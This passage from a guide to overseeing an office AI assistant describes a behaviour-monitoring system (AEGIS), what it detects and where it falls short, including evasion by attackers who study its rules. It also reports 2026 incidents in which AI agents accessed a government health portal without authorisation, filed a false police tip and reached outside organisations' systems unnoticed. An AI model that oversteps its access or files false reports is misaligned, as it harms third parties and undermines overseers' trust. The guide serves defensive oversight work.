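3. A recorder in the kernel sends a signed report of the assistant's actions to a separate checking service, by default every second.
4. The service compares the report with the profile and writes its decision in a hash-chained log. Depending on how serious a violation is, it can slow the job, withdraw access to files, suspend the job, or end it and revoke its credentials.

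AEGIS checks what the assistant does, not which software the machine has loaded, so it is not remote attestation, despite the paper's title. An unmodified assistant that obeys a planted instruction could fail the check, and a modified one that stays within its profile would pass.

Li and colleagues report that AEGIS detected all four of their attack types in three trials out of three, after a median of about half a second. It raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions from six kinds of work, but with so small a sample the true rate could still be as high as 7 per cent. The team wrote both the attacks and the rules, so an attacker who studied the rules might evade detection.

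The paper describes two limits of the system. It detects only actions that the profile doesn't allow, and it reacts to a violation without preventing the first step. In the trials, between 50 and 519 bytes typically left the machine before detection, which is little data but enough for a password.

A tight profile suits a narrow job such as analysing one dataset. The office assistant's job is broader, since it has to read email from strangers and write to suppliers. A profile could catch it opening the payroll folder or contacting an unknown server, but would not catch a badly judged email to a real supplier.

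### Records that nobody read

In several incidents in 2026, agents' actions went unnoticed in someone's records for weeks or months. None of the reports describes an intruder altering the agent, so checking hashes would probably have found nothing wrong.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, OpenAI learned of it in August, during a wider review of past agent activity. It informed the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access. The government's own systems hadn't detected it either, and Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that an investigation would examine why.

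The delay was similar in Philadelphia, where Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September (Search Engine Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*) and told the police in the second week of October (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026). The police then found the tip in the site's records, where the system had marked it as spam, and called the delay "unacceptable".

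A third case shows how quickly evidence can be found once someone looks for it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its models reached the systems of three outside organisations, with the earliest cases in April. Anthropic began to review 141,006 stored test runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't detected anything. The company concluded that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

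Anthropic later explained that the review's automated search had missed a set of transcripts. It found them in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

The response was far faster where somebody was watching. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, describes a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which monitoring picked up unusual data leaving the system, and the team contained the incident within an hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built to watch its tests as they run. It can block an action, end the task and alert a person. The company also ran automated monitors over its stored transcripts.

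A small firm can divide the work in the same way. Suppose the office assistant makes 900 requests to its model a day and the administrator reads 18 of them (2 per cent), chosen at random. If one request a day leads to something improper, the same arithmetic as for a supplier's substitute answers gives the administrator a 45 per cent chance of having read at least one such request after 30 days, and a 95 per cent chance after 149 days. Because random reading is slow to catch rare events, the administrator also needs automatic alerts for a short list of actions, such as a first payment to a new account, a new scheduled task or a connection to an unfamiliar server. Random reading is still useful because it can turn up problems that nobody thought to put on the list.

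### When to inspect again

Some events make the last inspection out of date. Most of them call for a new check of only part of the assistant.

| Event | What to inspect |
|---|---|
| An update to the agent program, a package or a skill | The signature and the differences from the old version; then save new reference values |
| The supplier announces a new model, or the hourly tests raise repeated alarms | The model, and the prompt format that the supplier uses |
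| A person with access leaves, or a password or key leaks | Everything that the person or key could reach |
| The assistant gets a new account or permission | Whether it can now reach the logs, the backups or the saved hashes |
| A fixed file changes without approval | The whole machine, from outside |
| The log's last hash doesn't match the saved copy, or records are missing | Everything since the last copy that matched |
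| The publisher issues a security notice | The installed version, and how long it was in use |
| An outsider asks about an action that nobody can explain | The log for that day, then the memory file and skills |
| Somebody restores the machine from a backup | Lines and skills that the firm had removed since the backup |

Restoring a backup can bring back deleted lines, which is easy to forget. If the administrator deleted the line about invoices on Tuesday and restores Monday's backup on Thursday, the line comes back, and its place in the file makes it look approved.

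The firm also needs inspections on a fixed schedule, because a carefully made alteration may cause none of these events. If alterations happen at random times and the firm inspects once a month, an alteration that the inspection can detect will go unnoticed for about 15 days on average, and for a month at most. Goli argues that an assistant that can move money or change records should be recorded more closely than one that summarises public documents. By the same reasoning, it should be inspected more often.

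Records have to last at least until somebody inspects them. Anthropic found its January incident in August, when a 90-day log would no longer have contained it. The administrator should therefore record the date of the last good inspection and keep all logs and file versions since then. If that inspection was in March and the contractor left in June, the administrator has three months of changes to compare. A firm that keeps logs for only 30 days can check only the last of those months.
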